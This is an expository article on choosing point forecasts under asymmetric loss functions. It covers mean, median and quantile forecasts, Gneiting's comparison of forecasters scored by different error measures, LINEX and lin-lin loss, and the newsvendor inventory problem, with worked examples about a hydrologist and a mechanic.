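# Optimal point forecasts under asymmetric loss, and the separation of probability from caution

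## What makes a point forecast good?

A point forecast is a single number reported for an unknown quantity, such as next year's inflation rate, tomorrow's rainfall or the year in which a technology will arrive. A predictive distribution is the set of probabilities that a forecaster assigns to the possible values of the quantity, and a point forecast reduces it to one number. The best number to report depends on how serious different errors would be. The economist Clive Granger took up this problem in 1969, and the work that followed showed that when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other, the best number is usually not the mean. This makes published forecasts harder to interpret, because a high number may reflect a belief that the quantity will be high or a wish to avoid forecasting too low.

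Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, an essay on weather forecasting, gave "good" three meanings: a forecast can agree with the forecaster's own judgment, agree with what later happens, or help somebody make a better decision. Forecasters can meet the first standard easily by reporting their probabilities. It isn't obvious what that standard means for a point forecast, because the judgment is a whole distribution and the report is one number.

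### Errors, losses and a small example

The forecast error is the realised value minus the forecast. If a mechanic promises a car in three days and the job takes ten, the error is plus seven, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. A loss function assigns each combination of forecast and outcome a number for how bad the result is. Lee (2007), in *Loss Functions in Time Series Forecasting*, repeats Granger's requirements for one: a perfect forecast has zero loss, no error has a negative loss, and the loss never falls as the error grows in either direction. These requirements allow errors of the same size to have different losses depending on their direction, as they often do in practice. One of Granger's examples is reaching the airport ten minutes late rather than ten minutes early. Squared error and absolute error, the usual choices, treat both directions equally. Granger attributed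 the dominance of squared error largely to mathematical convenience.

Nobody knows the error in advance, so the forecaster uses the expected loss, which is the average loss across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The optimal point forecast is the number with the smallest expected loss.

Suppose the mechanic thinks a repair has a 40% chance of taking one day, a 20% chance of taking two, a 20% chance of taking three, and a 20% chance of taking ten because a part has to come from abroad. The mode, or most probable value, is one day. The median is two days, since at least half the probability lies at or below two and at least half at or above it. The mean is 3.4 days. Each is the best forecast under some loss.

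| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Probability of missing the exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day (mode) | 17.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 days (median) | 13.4 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 3.4 days (mean) | 11.4 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

For any distribution with a finite variance, the mean is the forecast that minimizes expected squared error. If Y is the unknown value and x is the forecast, the slope of the expected squared error with respect to x is −2 times the expected value of Y − x. This is zero only when x equals the mean, where the positive and negative errors cancel on average.

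Under absolute error, the best forecast depends on how much probability lies on each side of it. Raising the forecast by a small amount increases the loss by that amount for every outcome at or below the forecast and reduces it by the same amount for every outcome above. At two days, 60% of the probability is at or below the forecast, so raising it increases the expected loss. Lowering it does too, because 60% is at or above. How far the outcomes are from the forecast doesn't matter. If the part from abroad took thirty days instead of ten, the mean would rise to 7.4 days and the median would stay at two.

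When all misses are equally bad (zero-one loss), the best forecast of a count is the mode. For a continuous quantity, every exact forecast misses, so the loss needs a tolerance. The best forecast is then the midpoint of the interval of that width that holds the most probability, and it approaches the mode as the tolerance shrinks to zero.

Which of the mechanic's three numbers is the best forecast depends on how it will be used. A garage planning a hundred such repairs needs the mean, because the work will take about a hundred times 3.4 days in total. A customer who wants to know the day by which the car will more likely than not be ready needs the median. In a symmetric distribution with a single peak, all three numbers are the same and the choice doesn't matter, which may be one reason people so often leave it unstated.

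### The statistician, the optimist and the pessimist

Leaving it unstated can rank a clearly worse forecaster first. Gneiting (2010) showed this in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* with a simulated volatile asset. Each day's value is the square of a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. The variance of that draw is 0.05, plus 0.75 times the previous day's variance, plus 0.20 times the previous day's asset value, so turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days. The asset's long-run average value is 1.

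Three forecasters predict the next day's value. The statistician knows the whole process, including the current variance, and reports the true mean, which equals that variance. The optimist reports 5 every day, and the pessimist reports 0.05 every day. The statistician is clearly the most skilled. Gneiting averaged each of four common error measures over 100,000 forecasts. Absolute percentage error is the absolute error divided by the outcome, and relative error is the absolute error divided by the forecast. Lower is better on all four measures. The last row is for a fourth forecaster, Mr. Bayes, who is introduced below.

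| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician beats both the optimist and the pessimist only on squared error. The pessimist does better than the statistician on absolute error and far better on percentage error, while the optimist does better than the statistician on relative error.

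The pessimist wins only narrowly on absolute error, and a different constant might have lost, but a forecaster who ignores all the data shouldn't come close. The pessimist does well because the square of a normal draw is usually small and occasionally very large, so its median is only 0.455 times its mean. The asset comes in below the statistician's forecast on roughly 68% of days. The statistician forecasts the mean, but the median minimizes expected absolute error, so the statistician's forecasts are too high for that measure on almost any day. The pessimist's are too low for it, and in this simulation the two faults lead to nearly the same average absolute error.

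Percentage error favors very low forecasts. The asset's value is often close to zero, and dividing by it gives any ordinary forecast an enormous percentage error. A forecast near zero avoids this, because its error is about 100% on nearly every day. Relative error divides by the forecast instead, so it favors high forecasts. The optimist's relative error exceeds 1 only when the asset is worth more than 10, while the pessimist, who forecasts 0.05, has a relative error of 19 when the asset is worth 1.

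Mr. Bayes is the same statistician, except that he knows which measure will decide the ranking. On a day when the variance is 1, he reports 1 under squared error, 0.455 under absolute error and 2.366 under relative error. Under percentage error, a smaller positive number always does better, so no positive number is best, and Gneiting has him report one ten-billionth. Each forecast wins or ties for first under its own measure. All four come from a single predictive distribution, so they don't reflect different opinions about the asset.

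Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, ran a comparable experiment with a more competent rival than the optimist or the pessimist. Their forecasters predict when 10,000 products will fail, in months. Two of them have the same information about each product. One uses it correctly, while the other, also a pessimist, expects the remaining life to run out twice as fast as it really does. When both report means, this pessimist has the lower absolute error, 0.706 against 0.729. The better forecaster has the lower absolute error when both report medians, 0.686 against 0.754, and the lower squared error when both report means, 0.987 against 1.229. The differences are statistically significant. Each forecaster's beliefs are the same in all three comparisons, and only the pairing of the reported number with the error measure changes.

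### Saying which number is wanted

Mismatches of this kind are common. In its Survey of Professional Forecasters, the European Central Bank does not tell panel members which summary to report. When the ECB (2024) asked them what their point forecasts referred to, 46% named the mean, 23% the mode and 20% the median. In 2008, 75% had named the mean. If the forecasters' distributions are skewed, part of any movement in the panel's average forecast since then could come from this change in reporting rather than a change in expectations. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) notes that the Bank of England's 2019 Inflation Report avoided the ambiguity by giving all three summaries.

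In three business surveys that Gneiting collects, published between 1995 and 2007, between 44% and 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error, the measure under which the near-zero forecast did best. A firm that judges its demand planners this way encourages them to forecast low. The US Census Bureau planned to check its population estimates against the 2010 census using five measures, including root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. Gneiting calls minimising both at once impossible, because a different summary of the same distribution minimises each one.

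Gneiting prefers full predictive distributions, but where people insist on a single number, he considers it essential that whoever requests the forecast do one of two things. They can disclose the loss function beforehand, and the forecaster can then act as Mr. Bayes did. Or they can name the functional they want, which is any one-number summary of a distribution, such as its mean, median or 90th percentile. The meteorologists Allan Murphy and Harald Daan had called such an instruction a "directive" in 1985.

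Naming the functional helps only if the later grading matches it. This is what the idea of a consistent scoring function captures (a scoring function is a loss function that someone uses to grade forecasts). Let S(x, y) be the score for forecast x when the outcome is y, with low scores better, and let t be the value of the chosen functional for the forecaster's predictive distribution. The scoring function is consistent for that functional if, whatever the distribution,

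expected S(t, Y) ≤ expected S(x, Y) for every possible forecast x.

A scoring function is consistent for a functional exactly when that functional is an optimal point forecast under it. A forecaster who follows the directive to report the functional then never expects a worse score for doing so. This definition reverses the earlier optimisation by starting from the functional instead of the scoring function. The scoring function is strictly consistent if every other forecast has a strictly worse expected score. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean when the variance is finite. Absolute error is consistent for the median but not for the mean, which causes the statistician's problem.

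Many scoring functions can be consistent for the same functional. Under mild conditions, those consistent for the mean are all the functions of the form φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x), where φ is any convex function and φ′ its slope. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error. Other choices weight errors differently, but the mean is still an optimal forecast. For this reason Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2015), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, argue that a record of forecasts and outcomes can at best reveal which functional a forecaster was reporting, and never the exact loss function behind it.

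Some functionals have no strictly consistent scoring function. In 2010 Gneiting did not know whether the mode of a continuous quantity had one. Later work showed that in general it doesn't, and Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, showed that indirect methods fail too. No scoring function can therefore ensure that the 23% of the ECB's panel who report modes will score best, on average, by reporting them honestly.

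### A probability, a point forecast and a decision

Suppose a hydrologist gives a 30% probability to the river topping its levee tomorrow. That figure is a credence, the probability a person assigns to an event regardless of its consequences, such as flood damage to a town. Forecasters test such figures with proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score for reporting their credence.

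"The river will peak at 4.1 metres" is a point forecast. It depends on the hydrologist's predictive distribution for the water level and on the functional or loss function used to reduce it to a single number, so a reader who knows only the number cannot tell whether it is a mean, a median or something more cautious. Ordering an evacuation is a decision, and it depends on the probabilities, the available actions and the loss from each action under each outcome.

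Description and decision are easy to confuse in point forecasting because the mathematics treats a point forecast as a special kind of decision. In Gneiting's general set-up, a decision maker has a set of actions, a set of possible outcomes, a probability distribution over the outcomes and a loss for each pair of action and outcome, and picks the action with the smallest expected loss. In point forecasting, the available actions are the possible outcomes themselves, so the decision maker acts by naming a value. The losses assigned to errors can therefore affect a forecast of a river's level, even though the forecast is in metres and looks like a plain description of the river.

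The best point forecast depends on the loss function even for a yes-or-no event. A hydrologist who thinks a flood has a 30% chance can code a flood as 1 and no flood as 0. The mean is then 0.3, the same as the probability, and the hydrologist should report it under squared error. Under absolute error, a report of x between 0 and 1 has an expected loss of 0.3(1 − x) + 0.7x, or 0.3 + 0.4x. This is smallest at x = 0, so the hydrologist should report "no flood" despite the 30% chance of one.

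Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, give one possible directive as forecasting an event whenever its probability exceeds a given threshold. If two agencies both put the probability of a river flooding at 30%, but one has a threshold of 20% and the other 50%, the first will forecast a flood and the second won't. A reader who doesn't know the thresholds can't tell that the agencies agree on the probability.

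## How far should a forecast move from the mean when one kind of error costs more?

Suppose a hydrologist has a normal predictive distribution for the height of tomorrow's river crest, and forecasting too low is worse than forecasting too high. The optimal point forecast is then above the mean, by an amount that depends on the loss function and on how uncertain the hydrologist is. Granger worked out the simplest case in a 1969 paper, *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (reprinted 2001).

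### Granger's constant and its limits

Granger's result applies to Gaussian processes, series whose values at different dates are jointly normal. The optimal forecast for such a series is the mean of the predictive distribution plus a constant. If the constant is 10 cm, the hydrologist adds 10 cm to the mean every time, whether the river is low or high. Granger also suggested this correction for other processes, calling it "useful, although suboptimal".

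The constant is zero when the loss is symmetric and the predictive distribution is symmetric with a single peak. Granger (1999) pointed out in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions* that symmetry alone isn't enough. If a river is equally likely to crest at 1 or 3 metres, and a user minds only errors of more than 10 cm, then a forecast of the mean, 2 metres, is certain to fail, while a forecast of either 1 or 3 metres will succeed half the time.

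Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, identified two limits to the 1969 result. The result assumes a Gaussian process, in which the variance of the forecast error is the same at every date, but in many economic and financial series this variance rises and falls. It also assumes that the loss depends only on the error, so that missing by 10 cm is equally bad at every river level.

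Their Proposition 1 drops the assumption of constant variance, but assumes that the predictive distribution is normal at each date. The optimal forecast is then the mean plus a shift that depends only on the loss function and the current variance.

Let the unknown value be Y = μ + X, where μ is the mean and X is the part the forecaster can't predict, and let the forecast be μ + s. The forecast error is X − s, because μ cancels, so the expected loss is E[L(X − s)], where L is the loss function. If Y is normally distributed, X is normal with mean zero, and its variance determines the rest of its distribution. The best value of s can therefore depend on the loss function and the variance, but not on μ.

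Proposition 2 drops the assumption of normality with almost no change to the proof. The distribution of X may now be skewed or have fat tails, and these features may vary over time. The best shift depends on the loss function and on all the moments of order two and higher, such as variance and skewness. The proposition also holds if the forecaster measures the shift from the median instead of the mean.

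Under asymmetric loss, some apparently unpredictable series are worth forecasting. One example is the random draw behind Gneiting's simulated asset, which follows a GARCH process, a standard model of financial volatility. The draw's mean is zero every day, so a forecaster facing squared error should always forecast zero. With asymmetric loss, the best forecast changes daily with the variance. Proposition 1 applies one day ahead. Several days ahead, the predictive distribution is generally no longer normal, so the forecaster needs Proposition 2.

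Both propositions still require a loss that depends only on the error. Cressie (2022), in *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment*, describes a simple exception, squared error multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome. The best forecast under this loss is the mean of a distribution that gives more probability to the more heavily weighted outcomes. If the outcome is always positive and the weight is the outcome itself, the best forecast is E[Y²]/E[Y], which equals the mean plus the variance divided by the mean. With a standard deviation of 20, the shift is 4 when the mean is 100 and 2 when the mean is 200. For losses of this kind, Christoffersen and Diebold approximate the best forecast with a quadratic function of the mean and variance, choosing the coefficients that give the lowest average loss over a long simulated series.

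### LINEX loss

Calculating the shift requires a specific loss function. The economist Hal Varian introduced LINEX loss in the mid-1970s for real estate assessment. Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, applied it to regression forecasts, and it is still in use: *Focused Information Criteria* (2026) suggests it for estimating high water levels in flood prediction. The name is short for "linear-exponential". For a forecast error e, the loss is

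L(e) = b[exp(ae) − ae − 1], where b > 0 and a ≠ 0.

The constant b sets the units of loss and doesn't affect the best forecast. The constant a controls the asymmetry. When a is positive, the loss grows roughly exponentially with the size of an underprediction and roughly linearly with the size of an overprediction. A negative a reverses this. (Zellner and Cressie both define the error as the forecast minus the outcome, so the signs in their formulas are the other way round.)

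Suppose the hydrologist measures errors in centimetres, with a = 0.05 and b = 1.

| Size of error | Loss if the forecast is too low | Loss if the forecast is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 20 cm | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| 40 cm | 4.39 | 1.14 |
| 60 cm | 16.09 | 2.05 |

For small errors, LINEX loss is nearly proportional to squared error, so underpredictions and overpredictions of the same size produce about the same loss. An underprediction of 60 cm produces almost eight times the loss of a 60 cm overprediction.

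To find the best forecast x, substitute e = Y − x and take the average. The expected loss is

b{exp(−ax) E[exp(aY)] − a(E[Y] − x) − 1}.

When a is positive, raising x makes the exponential term smaller and the linear term larger. The two effects balance when exp(−ax) E[exp(aY)] = 1, so the optimal forecast is

x* = (1/a) log E[exp(aY)].

The expected loss is strictly convex in x, so this is its unique minimum. The formula applies only when E[exp(aY)] is finite, which rules out distributions with heavy upper tails.

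Cressie notes that the optimal forecast is above the mean whenever underprediction causes the larger loss. This follows from Jensen's inequality. The exponential function curves upward, so the average of exp(aY) is greater than exp(aE[Y]) unless Y is certain.

The formula works for any distribution with a finite E[exp(aY)], including the mechanic's distribution of repair times, which had a mean of 3.4 days and a 20% chance of ten days. The LINEX forecast for that repair is 4.05 days with a = 0.1, 6.9 days with a = 0.5 and 8.4 days with a = 1. As a increases further, the forecast approaches ten days, the longest possible repair.

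For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², E[exp(aY)] equals exp(aμ + a²σ²/2), and the optimal forecast becomes

x* = μ + (a/2)σ².

If the crest has a mean of 100 cm and a standard deviation of 20 cm, and a = 0.05, the hydrologist should forecast 100 + 0.025 × 400 = 110 cm. If the standard deviation doubles to 40 cm, with the same mean and the same a, the forecast should be 140 cm, which is four times as far from the mean.

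For a distribution that isn't normal, the mean and the variance term are the first two terms of a longer series. The next term is a²/6 times the third central moment, which is positive when the long tail is on the high side. For the mechanic with a = 0.1, the mean is 3.4, the variance term adds 0.57 and the third-moment term adds 0.09. The total, 4.06, is very close to the exact answer.

### Standard deviation or variance?

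Not all asymmetric losses produce the quadrupling seen with LINEX. Granger's 1999 paper considers homogeneous loss functions, for which multiplying every error by the same positive number multiplies every loss by a common factor. For example, if the loss is squared error with a heavier weight on underpredictions, doubling all the errors makes every loss four times as large. If the standardized errors always have the same distribution, this rescaling leaves the best forecast the same number of standard deviations from the mean. The optimal forecast is therefore the mean plus k standard deviations, where k is a constant.

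LINEX loss isn't homogeneous. In the hydrologist's example, doubling an underprediction from 20 to 40 cm multiplies the loss by about 6, while doubling an overprediction of the same size multiplies it by about 3. More uncertainty makes large errors more likely, and it also makes the loss from a typical underprediction larger relative to the loss from an overprediction of the same size.

With a homogeneous loss and a distribution of constant shape, a forecaster always reports the same percentile. The LINEX hydrologist's percentile rises with the standard deviation, from the 55th at 5 cm to the 69th at 20 cm and the 84th at 40 cm. Somebody who saw only the percentiles might wrongly conclude that the hydrologist had become more afraid of underprediction, when only the standard deviation had changed.

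One way to choose a is to ask the person who bears the losses. *Real Estate Price Prediction* did this with an estate agent, eliciting parameters for LINEX and for asymmetric linear and quadratic loss, and used them to predict the prices of two properties.

Cressie gives a back-of-the-envelope calculation for floods. After the floods in eastern Australia in early 2022, the head of the Insurance Council of Australia said that typically 3% of the money spent on such disasters goes to prevention and planning and 97% to clean-up. Cressie uses this split to justify a forecast at the 97th percentile, which is 1.88 standard deviations above the mean for a normal distribution. Setting aσ/2 = 1.88 gives a = 3.76/σ. With a standard deviation of 20 cm, a is 0.188 and the forecast is about 38 cm above the mean.

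This is a rough guide at best, since the way governments divide their spending doesn't measure the harm from a forecast that is too low or too high. The shift also depends on whether the forecaster recalculates a when the standard deviation changes. If the standard deviation doubles to 40 cm and a stays at 0.188, the shift rises to 150 cm. If the forecaster recalculates a, the shift is only 75 cm, because the rule has become "add 1.88 standard deviations" and the loss function now changes with the uncertainty.

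### When a fixed margin is worse than none

Many people handle asymmetric losses by adding the same safety margin every time. Christoffersen and Diebold calculated what this costs when the variance changes. They compared three forecasts that use the same normal predictive distribution and the same LINEX loss. The optimal forecast uses the current variance, v. The fixed-margin forecast always adds the shift that would be right for the average variance, V. The third forecast is simply the mean. Their expected losses are:

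| Forecast | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Optimal: μ + (a/2)v | b a²v/2 |
| Fixed margin: μ + (a/2)V | b[exp(a²(v − V)/2) + a²V/2 − 1] |
| No margin: μ | b[exp(a²v/2) − 1] |

Suppose the river's average variance is 400 cm², a standard deviation of 20 cm, with a = 0.05 and b = 1 as before. The fixed margin is then 10 cm. The next table shows the expected losses for a mean of 100 cm on days with different amounts of uncertainty.

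| Current standard deviation | Optimal forecast | Loss, optimal | Loss, fixed margin | Loss, no margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 100.6 cm | 0.031 | 0.126 | 0.032 |
| 10 cm | 102.5 cm | 0.125 | 0.187 | 0.133 |
| 20 cm | 110 cm | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.649 |
| 40 cm | 140 cm | 2.000 | 3.982 | 6.389 |

On the calmest days, the fixed margin has about four times the expected loss of no margin. A forecast of 110 cm is two standard deviations above the mean on such a day, and the river will crest below it about 98% of the time. Even without the margin, a large underprediction is unlikely, so adding it lowers the exponential part of the expected loss by only 0.41 while raising the linear part by 0.50. In this example, the fixed margin is worse than no margin whenever the standard deviation is below about 13.8 cm.

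On the most uncertain days, the fixed margin is much better than none but far too small. Its expected loss is almost twice the minimum.

These comparisons are for particular days, and a fixed margin does better when its loss is averaged over calm and turbulent days. Suppose half of all days have a standard deviation of 5 cm and the other half 27.8 cm, which gives the same average variance as before. The average loss is 0.83 with no margin, 0.61 with the fixed margin and 0.50 with the optimal forecast, so the fixed margin achieves about two-thirds of the possible reduction in loss.

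A forecaster limited to a constant could do slightly better by adding 12.1 cm instead of 10, because LINEX loss gives turbulent days disproportionate weight. Under LINEX loss with normal distributions of changing variance, the best constant is never smaller than the shift suited to the average variance, so adding that shift always gives a lower average loss over time than adding nothing. Granger was right to describe a constant correction as useful but suboptimal, and the danger is in relying on it on an unusually calm day.

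### Biased and rational

A hydrologist who forecasts 110 cm when the mean is 100 expects to be 10 cm too high on average. Statisticians call this a biased forecast, and many economists have treated bias as evidence that a forecaster is irrational. Zellner objected to this inference. The hydrologist knows about the bias and could remove it by reporting the mean, but that would raise the expected loss from 0.50 to 0.65.

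Zellner showed that the same holds when the forecaster has to estimate the mean from past data. The usual unbiased regression forecast, which comes from least squares, is "inadmissible" under LINEX loss, meaning that another forecast does at least as well whatever the true parameters are, and better for some. Zellner's shifted forecast does better for all of them. He didn't conclude that every biased forecast is rational. A run of errors in one direction might also come from a mistake or an unusual period, and the errors alone aren't enough to tell which.

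An optimal forecast can be biased, and it can also lack other properties that economists usually expect of a good forecast. Patton and Timmermann (2005), in *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality*, list these properties. Errors one period ahead should be uncorrelated over time, and the variance of the errors shouldn't fall as forecasts look further ahead. Under asymmetric loss, an optimal forecast can violate all of these. In the hydrologist's case, if turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days, the forecasts stay far above the mean for a while, so large overpredictions come in clusters and the errors are correlated.

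For an optimal forecast, the marginal loss (the slope of the loss function at the error that occurs) averages zero. Under squared error, the slope is proportional to the error, so the errors average zero. Under LINEX loss, the slope is proportional to exp(ae) − 1. The hydrologist's errors have a mean of −10 cm and a standard deviation of 20 cm. With a = 0.05, the average of exp(ae) is exactly 1, so the marginal loss averages zero, with many small overpredictions balancing a few high-loss underpredictions.

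A forecaster with symmetric loss but different probabilities can report the same biased number. Someone who minimizes squared error and believes the crest has a mean of 110 cm will also report 110 cm. Patton and Timmermann give a general way to construct such probabilities. They multiply the probability of each error by the ratio of the marginal loss to the error, with the sign chosen to make the weights positive, then rescale so that the probabilities add to one. The biased forecast is the mean of the resulting distribution. For the hydrologist, an outcome 40 cm above the forecast gets 7.4 times the weight of an outcome 40 cm below it.

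Christoffersen and Diebold draw a similar connection to economic models in which people decide as if they were using distorted probabilities. Calculating with these probabilities is harmless as long as nobody mistakes them for what the forecaster believes.

### The bias shrinks as uncertainty does

If the hydrologist knew the exact height of the crest, there would be no reason to report anything else. Under LINEX loss, the shift shrinks quickly as uncertainty falls, because it is proportional to the variance. Cutting the standard deviation from 20 cm to 2 cm reduces the shift from 10 cm to 0.1 cm, or from half a standard deviation to a twentieth of one. Under a homogeneous loss, the shift would also shrink in centimetres, but it would remain the same number of standard deviations.

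The shift is aσ/2 standard deviations, so LINEX forecasts are close to the mean when either the asymmetry or the uncertainty is small. When a is near zero, LINEX loss behaves like squared error, as Zellner showed by expanding the exponential. The choice of loss function matters most when uncertainty is high. Two users with a = 0.05 and a = 0.1 would want forecasts 10 cm apart if the standard deviation were 20 cm, but only about 0.6 cm apart if it were 5 cm.

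Yano (2026), in *Invariant Measures as Estimators*, develops a general theory of how estimates behave as data accumulate. In this theory, a loss such as LINEX changes the estimate only at second order. In the standard case of n independent observations, the typical estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and second-order effects in proportion to 1/n, so with enough data the choice between two such losses makes little difference to an estimate of a fixed quantity.

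More data can't remove all of the uncertainty from a forecast of a future event. Zellner's formula includes the uncertainty about the regression's parameters and the randomness of the outcome itself. In the simplest case, where the forecaster estimates only a mean from n past observations, the variance to use is σ²(1 + 1/n). If σ is 20 cm and a = 0.05, the shift is 12.5 cm after four observations and 10.1 cm after a hundred. It never falls below 10 cm, however long the record, unless the hydrologist finds a better way to predict the river.

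### One distribution for many users

The calculations so far assume that the forecaster knows the user's loss function, but a published forecast usually has many users. Suppose a flood agency has the hydrologist's original loss function, with a = 0.05, and wants a forecast of 110 cm. A reservoir operator relying on the water might lose more from overprediction, with a = −0.05, and would want 90 cm. A researcher using squared error would want 100 cm. If the hydrologist publishes only the agency's 110 cm, the other two can't recover their own forecasts unless they know the agency's loss function and the current variance.

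In his 1999 paper, Granger concluded that forecasts based on means are optimal only in a very limited class of situations. He argued that forecasters generally need to provide the whole predictive distribution, which each user can combine with their own loss function. The distribution can also be used to forecast functions of the original quantity, such as flood damage if it depends only on the crest's height. Granger thought it implausible that anyone would have the same loss function for a quantity and for a function of it, such as its square, although researchers often proceed as if people did.

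He also proved that, whatever the loss function, no forecaster has a lower expected loss than one who works from the true distribution. The proof is immediate, because that forecaster chooses the number that minimizes the actual expected loss. As Granger acknowledged, the theorem doesn't show how large the advantage is. It might be too small to justify the effort of estimating a full distribution.

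A shorter summary is sometimes enough. If the distribution is normal, the mean and standard deviation determine it completely, so every user can work out a forecast from them. If the standardized errors have a stable shape, users with homogeneous losses need only that shape, the mean and the standard deviation. Without normality, users with LINEX loss generally need a complete description, because the average of exp(aY) depends on the whole distribution, especially its upper tail.

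Some users need more than a separate distribution for each date. A barge operator might care how much the river rises between Tuesday and Wednesday. The hydrologist's distributions for the two days don't show whether a high level on Tuesday tends to be followed by a high level on Wednesday, so the operator needs the joint distribution of both levels.

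## Why do unequal costs per unit of error lead to a quantile?

Under LINEX loss, each extra centimetre of underprediction does more harm than the one before. Many losses are closer to a fixed amount per unit of error. Suppose the town loses a = 9 for every centimetre by which the hydrologist's forecast is too low, and b = 1 for every centimetre by which it is too high. This loss is called lin-lin because it is linear on both sides of zero. The best forecast is then a quantile, the value below which a stated share of the distribution lies, and that share depends only on the ratio of a to b.

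### Raising the forecast by a centimetre

The hydrologist can find the best forecast by checking whether raising it slightly would reduce the expected loss. A small rise reduces the loss by 9 per centimetre if the river crests above the forecast and increases it by 1 per centimetre if the river crests below. For a normal distribution with a mean of 100 cm and a standard deviation of 20 cm, the expected reduction and increase compare as follows.

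| Forecast | Probability of a higher crest | Expected saving per extra cm | Expected cost per extra cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | 50% | 4.50 | 0.50 |
| 110 cm | 31% | 2.78 | 0.69 |
| 120 cm | 16% | 1.43 | 0.84 |
| 125.6 cm | 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 130 cm | 7% | 0.60 | 0.93 |

The hydrologist can lower the expected cost by raising the forecast until it reaches 125.6 cm, the 90th percentile. Beyond that point, raising it further adds more expected cost from overprediction, which is likely, than it saves from underprediction, which is unlikely.

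In general, let F(x) be the probability that the outcome is at or below x. Raising the forecast saves a[1 − F(x)] per unit and costs bF(x). For a continuous distribution, the two are equal when

F(x*) = a/(a + b).

The slope of the expected loss, (a + b)F(x) − a, never falls as x rises, so the point x* where it equals zero is a minimum. When a equals b, F(x*) = 1/2, so x* is the median, as it should be for absolute error.

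For a normal distribution the forecast is

x* = μ + σΦ⁻¹(a/(a + b)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean. For 0.9 that number is 1.28. Christoffersen and Diebold also work out the expected losses. The best forecast has an expected loss of (a + b)σφ(z), where z is its distance above the mean in standard deviations and φ is the standard normal density. That comes to about 35 in this example, against about 80 for reporting the mean.

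Lin-lin loss is homogeneous, so the optimal shift is a fixed number of standard deviations, and the expected loss grows in proportion to the standard deviation. If the standard deviation doubles to 40 cm, the forecast rises to 151 cm and the expected loss to 70. A margin fixed in centimetres can be worse than no margin on calm days. With a standard deviation of 5 cm, adding the usual 25.6 cm gives an expected loss of 25.6, compared with 19.9 for the mean and 8.8 for the correct margin of 6.4 cm.

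Only the last formula needs a normal distribution. For any other shape, as Christoffersen and Diebold point out, the forecaster can draw the cumulative distribution and read off the value at height a/(a + b). Unlike with LINEX loss, the upper tail can be heavy as long as the mean is finite.

Suppose that, for the mechanic's repair, each day of underprediction costs three times as much as a day of overprediction. The best forecast is then the 75th percentile, which is three days, because the repair has a 60% chance of taking at most two days, a 20% chance of taking three and a 20% chance of taking ten. This forecast is below the mean of 3.4 days, even though forecasting too low is the worse mistake. That can't happen with LINEX loss. Under lin-lin loss, caution raises the forecast from the median, here two days, and the median can be well below the mean when the distribution has a long upper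 tail.

At a ratio of four to one, the mechanic has no unique best forecast. Exactly 80% of the probability is at or below three days, so every number from three to ten has the same expected loss. At higher ratios the answer is ten days. (In a distribution with no upper limit, the forecast would keep rising as the ratio grew.)

### The newsvendor

A newsagent buys papers in the morning for 4 each, sells them for 10 and returns unsold copies for 1. Demand is normal with a mean of 100 copies and a standard deviation of 20. The newsagent forgoes a profit of 6 on each copy too few and loses 3 on each copy too many. If the order exactly matched demand, the profit would be 6 times demand. The actual profit is that amount minus a lin-lin loss with a = 6 and b = 3. Since the order doesn't affect demand, the order that maximizes expected profit is the one that minimizes expected lin-lin loss.

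With price p, cost c and salvage value s, the best order is the quantile at

(p − c)/(p − s),

which operations researchers call the critical fractile. Here it is 6/9, or two-thirds, and the order is about 108.6 copies.

The order is a decision based on the forecast, which is the demand distribution and does not include prices. If the publisher raises the wholesale price to 7, the critical fractile falls to one-third and the order falls to 91.4, although the newsagent's beliefs about demand have not changed. Someone who mistook the orders for forecasts of demand would think he had become pessimistic about the number of customers.

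*125 years of inventory management, 100 years of EOQ* traces the problem to an 1888 paper by the economist Francis Edgeworth about how much cash to keep in stock. It reports that the fractile rule also holds for the standard policies of repeated ordering when they are set to minimize total cost.

Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951), in *Optimal Inventory Policy*, derived a more general rule for a firm or public agency. Their model allows a penalty for each missing unit and a fixed penalty for running out at all. If there is no fixed penalty and the purchase price doesn't depend on the size of the order, the best stock is a quantile of demand. If there is only a fixed penalty, the best percentile also depends on how spread out demand is. For example, if demand is normal and the fixed penalty is 100 times the cost of stocking one extra standard deviation of demand, the best stock leaves about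 a 0.3% chance of running out. If the standard deviation doubles and nothing else changes, that chance rises to about 0.7%. The hydrologist can use the 90th percentile every day only because the town's losses are per centimetre of error.

Some earlier writers on inventories started from an acceptable probability of running out, without discussing costs. Arrow and colleagues objected that such a probability already implies a judgment about the damage from a shortage. Lin-lin loss makes that judgment explicit, because a forecast at quantile p is optimal when a/b = p/(1 − p). The 90th percentile therefore corresponds to a cost ratio of 9 to 1, the 95th to 19 to 1, and Cressie's flood forecast at the 97th to about 32 to 1. Arrow and colleagues also recommended that an agency with only rough estimates of its penalties check whether the resulting chance of a shortage seems reasonable.

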